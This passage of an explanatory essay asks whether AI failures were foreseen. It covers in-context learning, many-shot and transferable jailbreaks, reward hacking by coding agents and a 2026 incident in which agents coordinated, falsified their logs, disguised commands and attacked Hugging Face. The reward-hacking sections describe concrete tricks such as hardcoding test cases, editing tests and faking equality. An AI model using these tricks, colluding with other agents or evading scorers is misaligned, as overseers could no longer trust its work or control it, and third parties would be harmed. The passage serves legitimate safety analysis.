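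Later work has confirmed the result more precisely in small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers trained a two-layer transformer to copy the right label from its prompt. At first it learned only to pick at random between the two labels in the prompt. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, accuracy rose to 99.99 percent, and induction heads formed at the same time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer whose training the researchers could track with 19 numbers. Three of them, which together make up an induction head, grew much larger than the others. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed in much the same way, but slightly faster. These results don't show how much of the few-shot performance of a model like GPT-3 comes from induction heads.

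### Implicit gradient descent

Another group of researchers proposed that a transformer runs a small training procedure inside itself. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in training, moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w times x, and start with w at zero. For examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), one step of size η on half the squared error gives

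w = η · Σ xᵢyᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

η · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w becomes 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6, which is correct. The second formula compares the new input with each example input, multiplies that example's answer by the result, and adds the products. An attention head can do the same calculation. One layer could therefore perform one step of gradient descent, and several layers could perform several steps, without changing the transformer's own weights.

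Ekin Akyürek and colleagues investigated this idea in 2023 with simple linear problems of this kind. A paper listed in *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) makes a much stronger claim in its title, that GPT models "secretly" perform gradient descent. Another study in the survey, also on linear problems, found that transformers learn higher-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error and so need fewer steps. Gradient descent was therefore probably the wrong algorithm, at least for those problems, but the general idea that a network can learn to run a learning procedure has held up. Most of the evidence comes from small models and numerical tasks, so it is hard to say how much of it applies to a large model continuing a list of French words.

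### A new category, or a known one in an unexpected place

The first of the test's five steps is to describe the behavior. A model does better at a task when its prompt contains examples, with no change to its weights. This description is specific enough because a developer can score a model with and without examples. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell had seen this behavior by 2001 and had a mechanism for it. Training on varied tasks, with the answers included in the input sequence, produces a network that adapts to its input.

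The argument for calling in-context learning a known category is that little had to change between recurrent networks and GPT-3. The measurement is the same for both, and so is the mechanism if a collection of web pages is seen as a varied set of tasks. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, makes this connection and uses the older term, "meta-learning".

The argument for a new category is that language models need different safeguards from networks trained on a chosen family of tasks. Someone who trains a network on chosen tasks can check the list to see roughly what the network will be able to pick up, and can leave off a dangerous task. A language model's developer has no such list, and can only filter billions of words of training text or test the finished model. The two kinds of network therefore need separate entries, just as mesothelioma needed its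 own entry beside the older warnings about asbestos.

The second argument is stronger for anyone who wanted to prevent harm, and the first for anyone who only wanted to detect the ability. Both arguments depend on the date. Until 2018, the relevant findings were published, much as the reaction rates and Lovelock's measurements were before 1974, but nobody seems to have combined them into a reason to expect few-shot learning from text prediction. The verdict for that period is "unforeseen by anyone", but it is provisional because OpenAI acknowledged that others had published similar hypotheses, and Radford and colleagues were partly inspired by a 2018 report that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names.

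From February 2019 the verdict changes to "foreseen with unknown onset". OpenAI had a description of in-context learning and a mechanism for it, and took both seriously enough to train a model a hundred times larger, but it had no sound way to predict which tasks would work at which size. Bommasani and colleagues' account therefore fits the period before GPT-2 better than the period when OpenAI built GPT-3.

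Even the onset of in-context learning is hard to date, because it depends on the measure. By the measure Olsson and colleagues used, it appears early in the training of quite small models, but when measured by two-digit addition, it was barely visible in a model with 1.3 billion weights. People who say in-context learning "appeared" with GPT-3 usually mean that it became good enough to be useful.

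### Long prompts and safety training

GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 word fragments at a time, enough for a few dozen examples. Developers later raised this limit by a factor of a hundred or more so that users could supply whole books and code projects, while also fine-tuning their models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that longer prompts could undermine this fine-tuning. A very long prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests could lead a model to comply as well, and the effect grew with the number of examples.

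This follows quite directly from what was already known. Brown and colleagues had reported in 2020 that more examples usually, though not always, improve performance. Safety training changes the weights, while in-context learning changes the model's behavior without changing them, so a prompt can work against the training. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues also warned, more generally, that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context.

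That warning did not specify which behavior would change. A developer who acted on it might have repeated the refusal tests after a hundred pages of ordinary prose and found nothing wrong, because the prompt has to contain examples of the unwanted behavior. Designing the right test required combining the warning with the few-shot results. The warning was therefore too broad to count as foresight for detecting the problem, but it was more useful for preventing it, since a developer could have lengthened prompts in stages and tested at each one.

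## Jailbreaks that transfer between models

Companies fine-tune their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Jailbreaks are inputs that get past these refusals, such as the very long prompts that weaken safety training. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues reported that jailbreaks they had found on open models, whose weights anyone can download, also worked on closed commercial models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

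By then it was common knowledge that people could jailbreak chatbots, but transfer still counts as its own category because it calls for a different safeguard. Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder for outsiders to search for weaknesses, but it helps much less if they can find a jailbreak on a freely available model and use it on the secret one. The company therefore also has to test its chatbot with jailbreaks found on other models. Researchers had been writing about this kind of transfer for ten years, mostly in programs that label pictures.

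### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier labels a picture, for example as "dog". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. A picture made to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks with a different number of layers. Szegedy's team was most surprised that this also happened with networks trained on different pictures.

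Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. Someone who raises every pixel value by a small amount ε where the weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, raises the score by

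ε · Σ |wᵢ|

In an image with 150,000 pixel values and weights of size 0.01, changing each value by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 moves the score by 15 if the changes line up with the weights. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to this simple case to have the same weakness. Networks trained for the same task also learn similar functions, so a change that lines up with one network's weights tends to line up with another's.

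*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that Papernot and colleagues later showed that adversarial examples could also transfer between neural networks and older techniques such as decision trees. By 2016 researchers had also used images made on their own models to fool Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its model type or training data. That experiment is the closest early parallel to the 2023 result because its attacks also transferred from models the researchers could inspect to a commercial one they could not.

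An adversarial example normally works for one picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would fool a classifier when added to almost any picture. They found one for each of six well-known networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 255, and then tried each pattern on the other five networks. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label changed for three of the networks.

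| Pattern computed on | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on GoogLeNet | Tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

Patterns computed for one network fooled a different network on 39 to 74 percent of pictures, depending on the pair. A pattern always did best on its own network, but even the lowest rate would worry anyone relying on a secret design. Further training one of the networks on pictures containing such patterns helped only a little, reducing the rate at which a newly computed pattern fooled it from 94 to 76 percent.

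### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to classify pictures but that people cannot see. This would help explain why two networks can have the same adversarial examples, which there would be little reason to expect if the examples were random flaws.

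They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right animal. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each picture. For a faint texture in the fur, the average might be 0.3 on ordinary photographs and −0.2 after such changes. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the texture anyway, because its training doesn't penalize fragility.

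To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabeled. They imperceptibly changed a picture of a dog, for example, until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did the same for the rest of the set, choosing the target labels at random in one version. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. Since the visible content no longer matched the labels, the classifier must have learned from the imperceptible changes, so those changes carried real information about categories such as cats.

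This gives a mechanism for transfer, since two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up similar fragile features, and a change that reverses those features will mislead both. It also explains why the problem is hard to remove. When Ilyas and colleagues filtered the fragile features out of a training set, the resulting classifiers resisted attack better. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that they also became less accurate on natural images.

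The account does not cover every case, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that it did not fit an example by another researcher. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. These bugs should rarely transfer, so the current theory predicts that some attacks will transfer and others will not.

### From pictures to text

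*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) records that work on universal attacks soon spread beyond images. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues reported universal triggers for language models, which are short pieces of text that cause a chosen kind of bad output when added to any input. They tested several models, including GPT-2, and triggers found on one model also worked on others.

By 2019, researchers had shown that attacks could transfer between networks and to a commercial service, and that harmful triggers could transfer between language models. They had also proposed a mechanism based on shared training data. Chatbots did not yet have safety training to defeat, but they would learn from much of the same web text, so the mechanism plausibly applied to them too.

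### Where transfer failed

The same literature gave reasons for doubt. The 2017 survey already mentioned a counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues, which suggested that networks do not have to share weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes large studies in which pictures meant to produce any wrong label transferred easily between neural networks, but pictures meant to produce one particular wrong label mostly failed to produce that label on other networks. A jailbreak is arguably more like the second kind, because the chatbot has to give a usable answer to the forbidden question. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still described the fundamental reasons for transfer as "not well understood".

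Doubts continued in 2024, when Nicholas Meade and colleagues reported that text triggers transferred inconsistently among open models. The most thorough negative result was *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, so a picture can serve as a jailbreak. Schaeffer and colleagues gave three reasons to expect such pictures to transfer: they could jailbreak a model whose weights the attacker had, text jailbreaks transferred between language models, and adversarial pictures transferred between classifiers.

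Researchers tested more than 40 open models. A picture tuned to jailbreak one model always worked on that model, for many different requests, but had practically no effect on any other. This was true whether or not the two models shared an image network or a language model, and whether or not they had gone through safety training. A picture tuned to eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on every other model.

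Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions that would produce transfer. They built models from identical starting weights and gave some of them additional training data. A second AI model scored the replies for how harmful and useful they were. The picture brought the score to about 87.5 percent on the model it was tuned to, and raised it from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 on the near-copies. The effect faded when the same model was trained further, and the picture did not work at all on a near-copy built by a two-stage training procedure. Strong transfer appeared only when the researchers tuned the picture on eight close relatives of the target. They stressed that transfer attacks on such models may still exist and that they had merely failed to find them "despite serious efforts".

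This is useful evidence about foresight because the researchers explained their reasoning and then got a result that went against it. Nearly the same reasoning makes the 2023 finding look predictable now. Anyone who had confidently forecast both results from the older literature would have been right about text and wrong about pictures.

### What the chatbot developers knew

Earlier researchers had foreseen this kind of failure and proposed a mechanism for it, but nobody could soundly estimate the probability that a given jailbreak would transfer from one given model to another. Developers before 2023 were therefore in a state of uncertainty. They were also in institutional ignorance if the research had not reached them, but it had reached OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, who were among Szegedy's coauthors on the 2013 paper, helped found the company, and Sutskever was its chief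 scientist when it released GPT-4. Szegedy worked at Google, which made Bard.

That leaves "foreseen but dismissed" and "foreseen with unknown onset". A developer could reasonably have discounted the warning because images can be changed by amounts too small to see, but words can't, and because attacks were known to transfer inconsistently even between image models. But inconsistent transfer was a reason to test, and testing was easy, since a company can download an open model as easily as an attacker can. A record from before the middle of 2023 showing that a company had tried jailbreaks from open models on its own chatbot would support "foreseen with unknown onset" for that company. Without such a record, "foreseen but dismissed" fits better.

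### Universal jailbreaks in 2025 and 2026

Testers now call a jailbreak "universal" if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests on a single system, whether or not it works on others. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

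Some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the second, it took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. This matters for transfer because the usual problem is a public jailbreak that also works on the next system released. Companies had added separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful ones. Outsiders who develop jailbreaks on an open model have no copy of these programs to practice on, which probably makes their jailbreaks harder to transfer.

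Progress was uneven, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well systems resisted attack. The institute attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses.

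Companies put much more work into preventing jailbreaks in 2026, with mixed results. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's testers still found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

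Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, may have been the first leading model to break the pattern. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public competition with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular simple tasks. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim, days after the release, that someone had jailbroken the model. At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak but conceded that full protection is "probably impossible" for any model.

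Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that they could produce the same results, so the jailbreak had given nobody a new ability.

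In July the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. When safeguards differ this much, an attacker has less need for a jailbreak that transfers to the best-defended model, because a poorly defended one may be capable enough.

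## Reward hacking in coding agents

A jailbreak requires someone who wants the model to misbehave, but reward hacking can happen even when the user asks for honest work. A coding agent is a language model that can repeatedly open files, change a program, run it and read the result. Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, often scoring them with tests, which are short pieces of code that run the agent's program and compare its output with the right answer. Training rewards the agent when its program passes the tests, even if the program doesn't do the job.

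### How training reinforces a hack

Suppose an agent has to write a function that gives the number of days in any month, and three tests check it:

```
days(2023, 4) == 30
days(2023, 2) == 28
days(2024, 2) == 29
```

The agent can write out the rules of the calendar, including leap years. It can also write code that covers only these three cases:

```
if month == 4: return 30
if year == 2024: return 29
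return 28
```

This code passes all three tests but returns 28 days for July 2023. If the agent can edit the test file, it could instead delete the tests or change the expected answers. The score is the same in each case, because the scorer records only whether the tests passed.

Training makes high-scoring attempts more frequent, so the outcome depends on how often each kind of attempt scores. Say that honest attempts pass with probability q and hacks with probability h. In a simplified version of training, each new model makes honest attempts and hacks in the proportions in which they passed last time. The odds of a hack after n rounds are then

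odds(n) = odds(0) · (h/q)ⁿ

Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is a hack, hacks always pass, and the tasks are so hard that honest attempts pass one time in five. Over four rounds of training, the share of hacks grows from 1 percent to 5, 20, 56 and then 86 percent. If honest attempts pass nine times in ten, hacks reach only 1.5 percent in the same four rounds. If the task is impossible, honest attempts never pass and training reinforces only hacks. Real training changes the share in smaller, noisier steps, but in the same direction.

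### Warnings from economics, games and program repair

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) applied the law to a cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

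Amodei and colleagues attributed such failures to general causes, not to careless designers. A more complex agent with more strategies open to it is more likely to have an exploitable flaw in its reward, just as a longer program tends to have more bugs. A computer also has to calculate the reward, so an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with the calculation. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, but gave no date.

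OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never needed to finish, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

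People who worked on automatic program repair had already seen reward hacking in code. GenProg, a system that mutates a faulty program and keeps the versions that pass the most tests, had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, since an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched files of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every program.

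Less dramatic failures were more common. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) describes two evaluations of GenProg on the same 105 bugs. The 2012 evaluation counted 55 repairs, based on whether the tests passed. The 2015 evaluation counted 2, based on whether a developer would accept the repair. The paper attributes the gap partly to tests that specified correct behavior too loosely, and partly to possible subjectivity in judging the repairs. Passing loose tests was weak evidence of a repair.

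DeepMind researchers built tests for the problem and publicized real cases of it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) offered small test environments for reward gaming and other failures. The two standard learning algorithms it tested failed, which the paper considered "to be expected" because neither had any mechanism to prevent these failures. Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) listed real cases, including the deleted answer file, which even reached general readers through the blog Boing Boing.

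By 2020 the list had about 60 entries. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explained why better agents could produce worse results. A strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, so the weaker one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. They also pointed out that designers of real systems may wrongly assume that the surrounding software has no security flaws for an agent to discover. As an extreme case, they imagined an advanced system hijacking its own computer to set its reward to a high value.

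A 2022 theorem suggests that careful design can't completely prevent reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if raising the score on one can never lower the score on the other. If an agent can choose any behavior, including random mixtures, two rewards that rank behaviors differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs do always exist when the agent is restricted to a limited set of behaviors.

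### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether reward hacking increases with an agent's ability. It used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each had a true reward, which represented what the designer wanted, and one or more proxies that a designer might use instead. Some of the nine proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the system.

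Pan and colleagues trained agents on the proxies and then scored them on the true rewards. They varied the number of weights in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. To check whether size was a fair stand-in for ability, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average journey got much longer because the cars on the ramp never moved.

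Five of the nine proxies led to a loss of true reward, and in four of those the change was abrupt. At a critical network size, the proxy score rose sharply and the true score dropped. In the fifth case, there was no sudden jump, but larger networks gave the diabetic patient more insulin, which reduced the medical risk but cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. The other four proxies did not reduce true reward as the networks grew. The thresholds therefore depended on the combination of task and proxy, and a size that was safe for one combination was little evidence of what would be safe for another.

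Two obvious precautions would not have helped much. The first is checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true goal. In most of the simulations the two were strongly correlated, and hacking happened anyway. The second is comparing a new agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every automatic detector of this kind that Pan and colleagues tried did little better than chance on at least one task.

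They concluded that extrapolating from trends would not catch every case and that researchers should "continue to expect surprises". The networks were tiny compared with language models, and the researchers had made the rewards flawed on purpose, so nobody could use the study to predict when coding agents would start to hack. But it gave good reason to think that smaller agents would provide little warning.

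### Onset in coding products

Reports of language models gaming their tests became common from late 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models, including OpenAI's o3, were cheating on its research-engineering tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. In one case, the model replaced the function that tells the time, which misled the scoring program. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate comparison of models from 2024 and 2025, also found that o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 hacked less than the older Claude 3.7, so newer models did not always hack more.

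Hacking is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because someone has to read each solution to see whether it is honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same code. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so any pass was a hack. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a similar method in 2016, planting weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch agents that exploit them.

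OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off software repairs and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off short problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that checked for the exact test input, as in the calendar example. A few methods were more elaborate, such as counting how often the tests had called a function and changing the answer on the second call, or returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

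Small changes in the setup greatly changed these rates. On conflicting short problems, GPT-5 hacked in 92 percent of cases under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strictest one. Letting agents quit and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting repairs from 54 to 9 percent, though it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought hacking close to zero but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. When Zhong and colleagues asked other language models to spot the hacks, the models caught 86 to 89 percent on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software repairs.

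### Rates in 2026

Rogero (2026) collected newer figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The table shows three of these figures beside the GPT-5 results.

| Model or setting | Task | What evaluators counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems with one altered test | Passes | 2.9% |
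| GPT-5 | Software repairs with contradictory tests | Passes | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Software repairs with one altered test | Passes | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, a METR benchmark | Attempts to hack | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs | Successful repairs that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| Several coding agents | Sessions with real users | Severe cases of overstating success or evading checks | Nearly 2% |

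Each rate measures something different, so together they do not form a trend. The 63 percent comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and had an AI model review 731 attempts. An agent that looks up a published fix spoils a benchmark result, but a customer might be happy with the fix. The last row is the closest to ordinary use, and a rate of 2 percent there is arguably more worrying than 80 percent on an early benchmark, since real users may rely on the work without checking it.

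Findings also differ on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models, and Zhong and colleagues found the same except among Claude models. A third benchmark, SpecBench, found less hacking in more capable models. The formula for training would roughly predict these mixed results, because a better model is better at hacking and also succeeds more often at honest work. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that also fits the formula, in which models that behaved on standard tasks could start hacking again on harder versions.

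Hacking also makes measurements of a model's capabilities unreliable. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's standard set of software tasks than any other public model it had run on them, and did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do. Research on emergent misalignment also provides evidence that models that learn to hack in training can become worse behaved in general.

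### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a computer hacking benchmark. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be used in the required way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for what followed was an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

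OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

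Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flags would have counted. To deceive this nonexistent scorer, the agents spent days trying to swap the target software for easier versions, alter the records of their own actions and tamper with the grading.

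The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked, and METR considers this a more important motive than finding solutions. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead because the research would help the others. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious.

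Some agents also risked their own tasks for the group by volunteering for experiments that could wreck their runs. "Recruiter" agents pressured those with little budget left. The agents they approached had often already seen a flag in a way they thought would disqualify them, so they had less to lose by volunteering. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else. The disguised commands METR noticed were small tests.

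Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, the two sides agreed in advance to cover only seven questions, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had to rely on AI models for much of the reading, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents in the incident had also used. Some commenters on the forum LessWrong did not think *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* should be called independent. These limits matter more for the findings about motives, which the researchers inferred from a large sample of written reasoning with the help of unreliable AI assistants, than for the counts of agents and messages, which came largely from a copy of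 the board.

### Who had foreseen the cheating

An agent can pass its automatic tests without doing the task, and that description of the cheating is specific enough to design a safeguard. A developer who expects this can hide the tests or check the work against a second set. By 2015 researchers had documented the problem in program repair and explained that a search for anything that passes the tests will find things that pass without doing the task. The same explanation applies to language models once developers train them on test results.

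Developers knew about the warnings because some of them had written them. Dario Amodei was an author of both the 2016 paper and OpenAI's account of the boat, and later co-founded Anthropic. DeepMind kept the best-known list of examples. But nobody had a date or a probability for the cheating, and Pan and colleagues had shown why studying smaller agents might not provide either. The cheating therefore counts as "foreseen with unknown onset".

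The verdict could be harsher for particular products. A company that let its agents edit the tests in 2025 ignored a failure that program-repair researchers had described years earlier. But hiding the tests made agents less useful, so a company might have known the danger and accepted it to get a better product.

### Who had foreseen the coordination and the scale

Parts of the July incident had precedents in older literature. Krakovna and colleagues had described agents that exploit security flaws and tamper with their reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case of concealment, in which a researcher removed any simulated organism that mutated to reproduce too fast in a test environment. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing while it ran. But these cases involve a single system or a population under selection, and none gives a reason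 to expect that separate agents would work together to deceive their scorer.

METR came closer in May 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR had studied OpenAI's internal models for that assessment, so OpenAI had little excuse for not knowing of it. The warning would have justified looking for unauthorized agents, but it was less useful for spotting authorized agents that were sending each other unauthorized messages.

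By then, OpenAI had more specific evidence that it had not noticed. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. According to Rogero, the company found out only when a system crashed in early July, then fixed the weaknesses it had found and continued training. Within days the agents had a new way to communicate. Coordination was a known behavior at OpenAI when the July 8 run began, but the company had underestimated how easily it would return. The behavior was almost entirely unforeseen outside the company.

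The number of agents is easier to explain. A commenter on LessWrong cites METR's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit as intended. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and spread them evenly across the targets, at least 6,000 would have faced an impossible task, and the 1,200 on the board would be at most a fifth of those. *ImpossibleBench* had shown nine months earlier that GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the benchmark's impossible software repairs. Anyone who knew about the broken tasks could have predicted that thousands of agents would cheat, and OpenAI could have found those tasks by checking them before the run.

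The number of agents that worked together, however, surprised people whose job is to study such behavior. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, lists five things she had wrong at the start. She had expected a few agents acting separately, with at most occasional notes between them, and had thought their goal was to get the answer keys. She had also not expected them to make sacrifices for one another or to work so hard on altering their records. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how much they foresaw, so an expert's admission that she had not foreseen this is fairly strong evidence that it was hard to foresee.

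One reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler account, that a system trying very hard to complete a task will find communication and concealment useful. On that account, what happened in July was ordinary reward hacking by more capable agents, and the only unknown was when it would start. This explains very well why agents tried to fool the scorer, but not why agents gave up their own chance of success for others, because an agent that hacks for its own score gains nothing from that. Rogero suggests that training may have reinforced the cooperation, because OpenAI kept training its models while they were cooperating on successful hacks. Rogero proposed this after the event, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

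Cotra takes the opposite view. She compares July with the typical hack of six months earlier, in which one agent edited a test or found an answer file, and considers the incident more than halfway to AI systems taking over, starting with the company that runs them. That estimate depends on her forecasts of what agents will do next, which go well beyond what happened in July. Her comparison is still a good reason to treat coordinated hacking separately, because coordinated hacking needs a different safeguard. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time may not flag an agent that does a small, harmless-looking part of a project shared by hundreds of agents.

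## Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model on code with security holes expects it to write code with security holes and otherwise behave as before. In early 2025, researchers found that such a model also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, and even on statements expressing a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

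### The insecure-code experiment

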